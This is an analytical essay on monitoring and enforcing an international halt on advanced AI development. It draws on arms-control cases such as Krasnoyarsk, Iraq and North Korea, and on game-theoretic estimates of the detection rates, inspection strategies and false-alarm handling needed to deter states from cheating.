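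A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about it (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). But a Soviet official had already conceded in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar broke the treaty. Dismantling began only in the spring of 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990), nearly seven years after the satellite found the radar. The delay did little harm because the radar never went into operation.

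### Iraq before 1991

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check it. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, but Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) estimates that Iraq put $5 billion to $10 billion worth of equipment and labour into its secret programme between 1981 and 1991. The programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

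Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, throughout the period of Iraq's secret nuclear work. Some of that work went on in buildings next to the ones they were checking. The declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to an IAEA account of the later inspections.

American intelligence was looking for the wrong technology in Iraq. To make bomb-grade uranium, a state has to separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. Most experts expected Iraq to do this with fast-spinning centrifuges, but it relied mainly on calutrons, which use huge electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s, but American analysts had discounted them as slow and inefficient, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Iraq accepted the inefficiency in order to use a method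 that nobody was watching for.

Iraq also planned a shortcut to a bomb using highly enriched uranium it had declared as fuel for its research reactors. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the regime told its scientists to recover that uranium for a weapon. They would wait until after the IAEA's routine November inspection, then take the uranium and have it ready for a bomb by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991.

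The programme came to light because Iraq lost that war. The ceasefire required Iraq to disclose everything, but its first declaration was incomplete and its second still left out the sites built specially for the weapons programme. An engineer who defected revealed the calutrons, many of which had survived the bombing. The IAEA's *Photo Gallery 2, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* has pictures of equipment that Iraqi staff melted into ingots to hide it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the inspectors carried out 30 campaigns between May 1991 and October 1997 and oversaw the destruction of the programme. This took years even though they had powers that no undefeated state would have granted.

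### North Korea's plutonium declaration

After North Korea accepted IAEA inspections in 1992, it declared how much plutonium it had separated from spent reactor fuel. Mauricio Baker recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that the first inspections showed it had separated more than it claimed. Plutonium is hard to lie about because one of its isotopes decays into americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate from a tiny sample when it was separated. Member states also passed intelligence to the inspectors, who concluded that North Korea was probably hiding facilities.

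The discovery led to years of diplomacy, but North Korea eventually withdrew from the treaty and built nuclear weapons. Of the four cases, this one was detected the fastest, but the response to it was the least successful.

### What exposed them

| Case | Time before exposure | Main means of exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Over 14 years from the convention's entry into force | Defector | Admission in 1992, military laboratories still closed |
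| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 4 years from approval, 2 to 2.5 from the start of building | Satellite | Dismantling from 1990 |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | About 10 years | Defeat in war, then inspections and a defector | Destruction under inspection |
| North Korea's plutonium | Found at the first inspections | Measurements and samples, with intelligence tips | Withdrawal and nuclear weapons |

The satellite spotted a huge structure in open country whose shape revealed its purpose. Laboratories and factories are harder to identify from above because the banned work happens indoors. Defectors could explain what went on inside, but no one can count on a defector coming forward when needed. Samples gave the quickest and most objective evidence, but only where a state had already let inspectors in.

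The Soviet and Iraqi programmes each employed more than 25,000 people and kept their most important secrets for a decade or longer. This is evidence against relying on leaks, though Katzke and Futerman think a secret AI project would be hard to conceal, since even the Manhattan Project leaked.

### From Iraq to the Additional Protocol

The IAEA missed Iraq's programme partly because its member states hadn't designed the system to find it. Inspectors checked declared facilities and had very limited powers to look anywhere else. Baker lists experts' explanations for this gap, but cautions that the experts offer little evidence for them. The negotiators apparently expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities. They also seem to have thought that most states couldn't build a complete nuclear fuel cycle, that wider access was politically impossible, and that the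 IAEA had no good way to search.

Iraq discredited the first of these beliefs and made wider access acceptable. The IAEA began to use legal powers it already had, such as asking for facility designs earlier and sampling the environment for traces of nuclear work. It then negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which states began to adopt in the late 1990s. States that accept it must report much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories, closed facilities and research that uses no nuclear material. These reports give inspectors more chances to notice that two accounts don't match.

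Inspectors can visit the additional sites at 24 hours' notice, and they can ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country. If the state can't provide access to a location, it must try to satisfy the inspectors another way, such as at a neighbouring site. The protocol binds only states that ratify it, so a government that plans to cheat can choose not to ratify.

Baker regards the protocol as largely successful. It helped inspectors find unexplained particles of processed uranium at three suspect sites in Iran. But he knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret nuclear fuel plant while under the protocol, so it has hardly been tested against the problem it was written to solve. It also works slowly. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared activity existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a standard agreement and a protocol. Inspectors also still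 depend on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look.

An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same gap that Iraq exploited. Closing that gap later would mean asking every state, including any already cheating, to accept new inspections.

### The mistaken case against Iraq

American intelligence overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes twelve years after underestimating them. The American government's paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) claimed that Iraq was aggressively pursuing drones to deliver chemical and biological agents, and probably still had banned missiles. In a dossier, the British government called Iraq's weapons "a current and serious threat". IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States and Britain still invaded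 in March 2003.

Searches of Iraq after the invasion found no active weapons programmes. An IAEA official said the agency's findings showed no Iraqi nuclear programme after 1991, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In 2008, the US Senate Intelligence Committee criticised President Bush and other leaders for misleading the public, according to a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Senator John Rockefeller said the leaders had presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent".

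The evidence was weak, and leaders then overstated it. The mistake was easier to make because Iraq had hidden equipment and understated its work for years, so when inspectors found nothing, it could look as if Iraq had become better at hiding things. Iraq found it very hard to prove that it had stopped cheating, because a destroyed factory and a hidden one can leave the same gap in the records.

A similar error could end an AI halt that every country was obeying. A government that wrongly accused a rival of cheating might resume its own AI development, and the rival would then have a real violation to respond to. Inspectors can reduce this risk by showing that a suspected country is complying, but only if governments are willing to believe them.

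### What the historical record leaves out

Historians can study only the violations that somebody discovered or confessed to, so successful cheating may be missing from the record. Baker finds that the strongest monitoring systems in nuclear arms control have no known major failures, but they have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If there were three attempts, a system that caught each violation only half the time would still catch all three one time in eight.

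There are two reasons to think that few nuclear weapons programmes remain hidden. A bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, so states that build one usually reveal it. New governments also expose their predecessors' secrets, as happened in South Africa. Both reasons are weaker for biological weapons and AI. A state could use a secretly trained model in cyber operations or weapons research for years without revealing that the model existed.

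Cases where a government considered cheating and decided against it are even harder to find, because the decision may leave only a few classified papers. According to Baker, neither superpower is widely thought to have kept far more strategic weapons than its ratified treaties allowed. Inspections and satellites may have deterred them, or they may not have wanted more weapons. When the United States and Russia agreed to further cuts in 2002, American intelligence doubted that it could verify Russian compliance on its own, but expected Russia to comply because a larger arsenal cost too much. Compliance with a treaty is therefore weak evidence that its monitoring works. Four known violations are also too few to show what fraction of states would cheat on a halt.

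### Where AI differs

Like the Krasnoyarsk radar, a large AI data centre is a big building with heavy power and cooling equipment that other states can observe without permission. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect such observation to reveal in broad terms a country's investment in chips and power, but not what the chips are computing. The analysts in 1984 could infer the radar's purpose from the angle of its antennas, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. There may also be no single large building to find if developers can split training among many small sites with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious.

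AI training also leaves no equivalent of the particles that exposed North Korea and Iran. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and traces can remain after the equipment is removed. The evidence of a finished training run is mostly records that its operator can delete. Baker suggests that chips could keep their own logs that reveal any tampering, but somebody would have to develop and install them before the violation.

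A violation of an AI halt would also be harder to undo. Workers could tear down the Krasnoyarsk radar, and inspectors could destroy Iraq's equipment, but an illegal training run produces a file. Its owner can copy it to another country in hours, and destroying the chips that made it doesn't destroy the copies. If a response took as long as it did at Krasnoyarsk, the violator could use the model for nearly seven years.

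Governments ran all four historical programmes, whereas private companies own most of the world's advanced AI chips. Private ownership can make cheating harder to hide, because a company's investors, customers and staff may notice when thousands of chips stop earning money. But it also provides good cover. The Soviet Union had to create a nominally civilian organisation to hide its laboratories, while a government that wanted to hide AI work could rent space in a real commercial data centre already running thousands of legal jobs.

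## How likely detection must be, and what must follow it

When governments were caught cheating on past arms treaties, the consequences ranged from the demolition of a radar to years of unsuccessful diplomacy. A state considering breaking an AI halt would have to estimate how likely others were to discover the violation and how they would respond. A short calculation combines the two estimates and gives the lowest chance of detection at which cheating is not worth the risk.

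### The detection threshold

Suppose a state is confident that its rival will comply. Let $H$ be its payoff if it complies too, $G$ its payoff if it cheats and gets away with it, and $K$ its payoff if others catch it early enough to respond. If they do so with probability $d$, complying is at least as good as cheating when

$$H \ge dK + (1-d)G$$

which rearranges to

$$d \ge \frac{G-H}{G-K}$$

The numerator is what the state gains by cheating successfully instead of complying, and the denominator is how much worse off it is if its cheating is caught than if it goes undetected. In Gan's baseline, successful cheating is worth 3.2 and mutual restraint 2.5. If the rival discovers the violation, it resumes its own development, and both countries end up in an open race worth 1.0. The detection threshold is therefore 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 per cent, as Gan also finds.

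His payoffs are illustrative, so the variations below show how far the threshold moves when the payoffs change. These variations are not his, and each changes one thing.

| Case | Successful cheating | Compliance | Getting caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 32% |
| Harsher punishment | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0 | 22% |
| Larger prize | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 63% |
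| Response to only half the findings | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 64% |

Failing to respond weakens deterrence as much as failing to detect, because a potential cheater's decision depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by the probability of a response. If other governments acted on fewer than 32 per cent of findings, even certain detection wouldn't deter a state with the baseline payoffs. If the prize were worth 5.0 and governments acted on half of the findings, the detection rate would have to be 125 per cent, so no monitoring system could deter cheating.

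Deterrence depends on how likely the cheater thinks detection is. A secret method that catches every violation deters nobody until governments suspect it exists. Gan also assumes that governments judge a gamble by its average payoff. A leader who likes taking risks, or who is about to lose power anyway, might cheat at odds that would deter a more cautious one.

### Deterrence without much assurance

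At the 32 per cent threshold, a state that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan treats detection as a constant chance per month, and in his example other states have 12 months to respond. Monitoring that just meets the threshold would take 31 months on average to find a violation. Such monitoring is enough to make cheating unattractive to a government with the baseline payoffs, but it protects poorly against a government that values the prize more highly or misjudges its chances.

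A state might therefore want to limit the chance of a successful breakout directly. Under Gan's formula, keeping that chance to 10 per cent would require monitoring that finds violations about six times as fast, after roughly five months on average.

When monitoring is weak, a clean record is also weak evidence of compliance. Suppose a state initially sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival is complying. If monitoring that catches 32 per cent of violations in a year finds nothing, the state's confidence rises only to 60 per cent. When Gan's game becomes a trust dilemma, a state needs at least two-thirds confidence before it prefers to comply. To reach that level, this state would need monitoring that catches at least half of all violations. Monitoring that catches 90 per cent would raise its confidence to 91 per cent.

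To conclude instead that its rival won't cheat because the rival has more to lose than to gain by cheating, the state would need to know how much the rival values the prize and fears the danger. Governments can't observe either.

### Inspection games

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so the chance of detection depends partly on where and when they look. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the mathematical study of this problem to arms control in the 1960s. Researchers have since applied it to auditing, insurance and pollution.

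In a simple inspection game, an inspection costs money but always catches a violation. If the inspector always inspects, the state complies and the inspections waste money, but if the inspector stops, the state cheats. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so each adopts a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities. The inspector inspects just often enough that the state gains nothing by cheating, which is 32 per cent of the time with Gan's payoffs.

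In equilibrium, a harsher punishment doesn't reduce how often the state cheats, because the inspector responds by inspecting less. Suppose the inspector is the rival government, whose payoff is 0.6 if it misses a violation and 1.0 if it catches one, and suppose an inspection reduces that payoff by 0.02 (an invented figure). Catching a violation is worth 0.4 to the inspector, so inspecting is worthwhile only if the state cheats at least 5 per cent of the time. In equilibrium the state cheats exactly that often.

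The inspector can escape this by committing itself in advance. If it announces that it will inspect slightly more than 32 per cent of the time, and can't back out, the state does best to comply. The inspector then pays for inspections that find no violations, but its average payoff rises from about 2.41 to 2.49. The mathematician Michael Maschler introduced this idea, called inspector leadership, and Avenhaus and colleagues argue that it applies naturally to inspection games. It is a reason to fix inspection rates and budgets in the halt agreement itself, because governments will otherwise be tempted to cut them after a few years without a detected violation.

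Inspectors also have to stay unpredictable. In an early model by Melvin Dresher, an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. If the inspector has one visit for two months and uses it in the first, the state can cheat safely in the second. In later models where the inspector can commit to a strategy, the state complies as long as inspections remain. An agreement with a small, published quota of visits would therefore be weakest just after the last one. Iraq relied on similar predictability in 1990, when it planned to take its declared uranium after a routine November inspection.

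The choice of site works the same way. If inspectors visit four of ten similar data centres, chosen at random, a training run hidden in any of the ten has a 40 per cent chance of discovery, which is above Gan's threshold. If the operator can guess which four they will visit, it can hide the run in one of the other six without risk of discovery.

### After detection, what?

These calculations assume that somebody will respond to a violation. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned against relying on that assumption. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters potential violators only if they fear consequences that outweigh their gains. He returned to the problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

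*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé expected most responses to a detected violation to be weak. He thought world opinion would count for little because people soon forget. Sanctions would deter cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would be hard to sustain. The injured government might care more about its other long-term policies than about punishing a past evasion. Iklé doubted that political and economic sanctions would work without military measures behind them.

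Iklé divided the military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have had without the agreement. They are a poor deterrent because a violator can gain by cheating and loses nothing if caught, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures add new military spending that could leave the violator worse off in the long run, but the injured country must bear a heavier defence burden and risk a more intense arms race.

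Resuming AI development after a violation is a restorative measure, since it returns both countries to the race they would have had without a halt. It still deters cheating in Gan's baseline because the race is much worse for the cheater than mutual restraint, with a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Iklé's warning applies much better to a government that sees no danger in AI. By Gan's formulas, such a government gets 2.8 from mutual restraint, 4.2 from successful cheating and 2.2 from an open race. It would lose little by going back to the race, so the detection threshold rises to 70 per cent. To bring the threshold back down to 32 per cent, other states would have to punish it until its payoff fell to –0.2, far below what it gets from the race. A threat to resume development is therefore least effective against the governments with the most reason to cheat.

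Other states may also have little interest in punishing a violation that doesn't threaten them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear violations, while East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. An AI project that could escape human control would threaten every country, which might make a coalition easier to form, but a training run slightly over the limit would not pose that threat.

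Who decides on the response also matters. The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons make the UN Security Council the last resort for serious violations, but the United States and China can both veto its decisions. If a halt relied on the Council, either could block its own punishment. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), discussing the abolition of nuclear weapons, questioned whether a court could act quickly and effectively enough to replace the Council. It regarded enforcement as more important than verification, because even with perfect verification, other states would still have to deter and defeat a state that broke the ban.

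### Threats that a government would carry out

A threat to resume development is credible only if the state making it would rather race than wait while the cheater gets ahead. According to Gan, this requires that the control the state expects to win back, weighted by its chance of surviving the race, be worth more than the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to everything else it values. In his baseline, the control is worth 1.2 and the cost and danger total 0.8, so the threat is credible. With his other inputs unchanged, it stops being credible if the chance of catastrophe in an open race exceeds 53 per cent.

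Governments could instead threaten the violator's project. In a follow-up to its draft agreement, MIRI proposes responses that start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate to destroying AI infrastructure. These threats could deter by punishment, which makes the violator worse off for cheating, or by denial, which stops the project from succeeding. Destroying a data centre does some of both, and the country that destroys it doesn't have to build dangerous AI itself.

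MIRI expects that leaders who believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone would demand proof that a country had stopped dangerous development, and would destroy its means of continuing if it couldn't provide that proof. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint". The threat would apply to members of the agreement as well as outsiders, and MIRI accepts that a country might see an attack on its infrastructure as grounds for military retaliation.

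Such a threat is credible against a nuclear power only if the violator believes others would rather risk nuclear war than let its project continue. A government that thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated may expect its rivals to back down. The threat is also out of proportion to most violations. Other states are unlikely to bomb a data centre over a training run at twice the legal limit, so a state could commit a series of small violations without expecting an attack. Deterring small violations requires smaller penalties that governments would actually impose.

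### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter each other without a treaty. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. It claims that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are easy to attack and hard to protect. Putting a large data centre underground, for instance, could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

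In the escalation they describe, a state would begin with espionage, then covertly degrade a rival's training runs or make its chips fail more often. It would then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. If those failed, it might consider physical strikes and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. They also argue that states will break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force. Gan's baseline doesn't support such a strong claim. In that baseline, the prospect of a renewed race deters cheating with a detection rate of only 32 per cent. The claim is more plausible for a government that sees no danger in AI, because such a government has little fear of a race.

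Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a rival could misread an act of sabotage and escalate. They recommend that governments make their readiness to attack widely known, agree on which actions are more serious than others, and build data centres far from cities. But some of the sabotage they favour would be hard to recognise, because training runs often go wrong unpredictably anyway. The victim may blame a software fault and start again, or blame the wrong country. An open attack would be clearer, but also harder for the victim to ignore.

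Saboteurs also need to find their target. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to detect undeclared data centres easily, but a covert project might rent space in a commercial facility or split its work among several small sites. They want rivals to accept inspections, so that states needn't rely on spying alone to decide whether an attack is justified. Deterrence by sabotage therefore depends on good monitoring as much as a treaty does. A mistaken accusation could lead directly to an attack on an innocent country.

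### False alarms

Gan assumes that every finding of cheating is correct, but real monitoring sometimes produces false accusations. When cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate system often produces them.

Suppose 5 per cent of states cheat, and monitoring catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant states. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured error rates for an AI halt. In 2,000 assessments, 100 would involve a cheating state and 1,900 a compliant one. Monitoring would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 95, so only 80 of the 175 flags, or about 46 per cent, would be correct.

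A second check improves this a great deal. The table shows the results when inspectors re-examine each flagged state with a method that has the same error rates but whose errors are independent of the first method's.

| | All assessments | Flagged once | Flagged twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating states | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Compliant states | 1,900 | 95 | about 5 |
| Chance that the state is cheating | 5% | 46% | 93% |

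The extra check also lowers the share of cheats the system catches from 80 per cent to 64. That is still twice Gan's threshold, but it is below the 70 per cent needed to deter a government that sees no danger in AI.

False alarms add up over a long agreement. If two states comply for ten years and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false flag every year, there is a 64 per cent chance that monitoring will wrongly flag at least one of them, which could be enough to end the halt. Requiring a second, independent flag would cut that chance to about 5 per cent.

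Punishing every flag would also weaken deterrence, because states that complied could be punished too. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the threshold in Gan's baseline would rise from 32 to 35 per cent. If deterrence worked well, a larger share of flags would be false alarms. If only 1 per cent of states cheated, a state flagged once would have a 14 per cent chance of being guilty.

Inspectors could avoid some false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they flag anyone, but they would miss more violations. Statisticians face the same trade-off when they test a hypothesis, and Avenhaus and colleagues present inspection as an extension of that problem. In an inspection, though, a government can study the test and choose the violation that looks most like normal activity.

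A second check is more useful the more independent it is of the first. If a faulty power meter makes an ordinary data centre look as if it is training a forbidden model, reading the meter again will repeat the mistake. Shared assumptions can also cause repeated mistakes, as when governments treated missing evidence in Iraq before the 2003 war as proof of concealment. A useful follow-up would draw on a different source, such as the operator's logs or interviews with its staff.

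### From a suspicion to a penalty

In the example above, a state flagged once is more likely to be innocent than guilty, so a flag should lead to an investigation before any penalty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), sets out how the response to an ambiguous finding could escalate.

Inspectors would first ask for an explanation. Past arms agreements created permanent commissions where experts from both sides could settle misunderstandings. If the explanation didn't satisfy them, inspectors could concentrate on the suspect site, sampling more of its chips and computing jobs and interviewing more of its staff. Such close inspection would cost too much to do everywhere. It would also give operators a reason to keep good records, since careless operators would face more investigations.

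If doubts remained, inspectors could ask to see information that the agreement normally protects. An automated test that usually gives only a yes or no might release more detail, and as a last resort inspectors might read the operator's code. Both a guilty state and an innocent one with military secrets might refuse. Nuclear inspectors can presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

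The accusers also have to convince other governments. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would see as authoritative and impartial. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but couldn't persuade its partners. Roberts writes that many friendly governments concluded they couldn't trust American evidence, though he adds that disputing evidence can be more convenient than joining a punishment.

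Intelligence can be too secret to share. War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* describes this problem with the 1987 treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. The United States could announce that Russia was cheating but couldn't reveal how it knew, and the treaty itself provided no way to share the details. Findings from inspectors both sides had accepted would be easier to publish.

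An investigation also takes time, and a cheater can keep working during it. Baker and colleagues suggest that in an extreme case, inspectors could demand that a state switch off some or all of its declared AI chips until they had finished. This would stop any violation on those chips, but it could be very expensive for an innocent state and wouldn't affect chips the inspectors didn't know about.

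Some suspicions will never be resolved. A state could exploit this by building up a serious violation from many small ones, each too ambiguous to prove. To discourage that, the working paper suggests imposing part of the penalty for an unproven violation, or the whole penalty with some probability. If states were penalised at 46 per cent certainty of guilt, more than half of those penalised would be innocent, so the penalty should be reversible, such as a temporary reduction in the computing power a state may use.

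## What monitoring costs the state that is monitored

A state may refuse an inspection even when it has no violation to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) reports that Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to visit the office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, but it also ran Saddam's personal security while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

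### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman, both political scientists, ask why rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons when doing so would save both of them money. They argue that a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors look anywhere at any time, but that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn other things, some of them useful in a war. They therefore consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete.

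In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Let $\tau$ be the probability that monitoring detects a violation. It must be high enough to deter cheating, as in the detection threshold above. But more intrusive monitoring also teaches the monitoring state more about its rival's weaknesses, and beyond some level it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if

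$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau_{\max}$$

where $\tau_{\min}$ is the least monitoring that deters cheating and $\tau_{\max}$ the most that is safe for the monitored state. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no upper limit, and the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

States can avoid the risks of inspection when spies and satellites are enough to check compliance. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They never agreed to limit aircraft, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers and only inspectors could have checked. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. France, which was relying on a British guarantee against German attack, would then have had reason to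 doubt it.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the security risk of being monitored matters beyond a few unusual cases. It is harder to show that this risk was decisive each time, because a government planning to cheat would also say that inspectors were spies. Their best evidence is what officials said privately, as documented in British cabinet papers and captured recordings of Saddam's meetings.

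### What inspectors could learn from a data centre

The trade-off is worst when the banned activity looks like a permitted one and happens in the same place as other secrets. *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, compares missile silos, which are large and distinctive, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI data centre falls between them because it is easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

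Inspectors checking that a training run stayed below a limit might ask how many chips the operator has, how it connects them, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. If inspectors saw the training code, they could take the laboratory's best algorithms back to their own countries. Access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, would be worse, because anyone who copies them has the model.

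Even a list of data centre addresses is sensitive. Inspections would show rivals where to strike, so members would have more reason to resist them if the agreement relied on threats to destroy or sabotage data centres.

Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of when an inspecting state might use what it learned against the agreement, though he does not make this calculation himself. In his baseline, mutual restraint is worth 2.5. If a country's inspectors learned enough for it to leave the halt and win complete control in an open race, it would still get only 2.2, because the race carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. A government that sees no danger in AI gets 2.8 from restraint, and would leave if it expected to win more than 65 per cent of control instead of half. The risk of admitting inspectors therefore depends heavily on how dangerous their government believes AI to be. The inspecting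 government could also stay in the agreement and use a stolen algorithm in a covert project.

One compromise is to inspect only the less sensitive sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this compromise on the grounds that access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets, and that imperfect monitoring may still be enough to support a deal. But if an AI halt exempted military data centres, a state that wanted to cheat could put its covert project in one. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors could examine it strictly without seeing much else.

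### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear tests, but they spent years negotiating over how much inspection was tolerable. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. In August 1960 the Soviet Union responded to an American suggestion of 20 visits a year by proposing three, according to a chronology in Time. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Khrushchev often said more than three would amount to spying.

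The gap narrowed, partly because of a misunderstanding. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing the United States would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

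War on the Rocks argues that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. An example shows why seismology couldn't settle how many visits were enough. Suppose there are 20 ambiguous tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would find the test 15 per cent of the time and seven visits 35 per cent, just above the 32 per cent threshold from Gan's baseline. With 100 ambiguous tremors, the chances would be only 3 and 7 per cent, far below it. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned that very little was known about Soviet earthquakes, and gave this as a reason why automatic recording stations, which the Soviets favoured, couldn't replace visits.

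On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The American negotiator Averell Harriman saw no point in arguing and proposed a ban without inspections that covered only the atmosphere, space and the sea, according to the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The parties signed it three weeks later. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted a treaty mainly to isolate China, so the number of inspections may have mattered less to Khrushchev by then than the long dispute suggests.

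The treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspection. That same month, the United States began preparing for a series of larger underground tests. Negotiators on AI might make a similar bargain by limiting very large data centres, which satellites can see, and leaving out small training runs and research into algorithms. Such a halt would be easier to agree on, but development could continue in the areas it left out.

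### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

*Proving the Negative* considers a milder agreement than a halt, under which the United States and China would continue developing AI but would have to declare any training run above a set size and let monitors check it. The article argues that even this agreement could set off a cycle. More monitoring gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. If monitors' access is restricted to protect those secrets, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the resulting doubt to demand still more monitoring.

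Inspectors might record a data centre's power use every second. Better software for analysing these readings would help them recognise a forbidden training run, but it would also help their government work out when a laboratory runs its experiments or when the host country's armed forces are busiest. The operator might therefore agree to share only hourly averages, which would make a short training run harder to detect. AI is likely to improve the software, so readings that an operator considers harmless today could reveal more when a rival reanalyses them in five years. AI could also help a cheater disguise its work.

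The War on the Rocks article proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that an agreement should separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the monitored state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

This argument comes from the history of arms control, and it isn't enough to establish how strong the cycle would be. Under a halt, some secrets would be worth less, because laboratories would have no upcoming frontier model whose schedule could leak. But existing weights and algorithms would become more valuable to a cheater, since nobody would be legally producing better ones.

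### The most a state would pay

Monitoring also costs money. In Gan's model a state pays for it only up to what it gains from cooperation. He measures monitoring by how many times a month it would be expected to discover a continuing violation. Each country in his baseline gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with an open race. Monitoring costs each of them 27 times its monthly rate of findings, so the most either would accept is

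$$m_{\max} = \frac{2.5 - 1.0}{27} \approx 0.056$$

findings a month. Deterring a violation at the start of the halt takes about 0.032. That costs each country 0.86, more than half of its gain, but both still prefer the agreement to a race. If monitoring cost twice as much, the most they would accept would fall to 0.028, and agreement would be impossible from the first day.

In the table below, the last two rows apply Gan's formulas to cases that he doesn't calculate.

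| Case | Findings a month needed | Most that both states would pay for | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 0.032 | 0.111 | Yes |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 0.032 | 0.028 | No |
| Leader would win 60% of control in a race | 0.048 | 0.051 | Barely |
| One government sees no danger in AI | 0.100 | 0.022 | No |
| Chance of a successful breakout kept to 10% | 0.192 | 0.056 | No |

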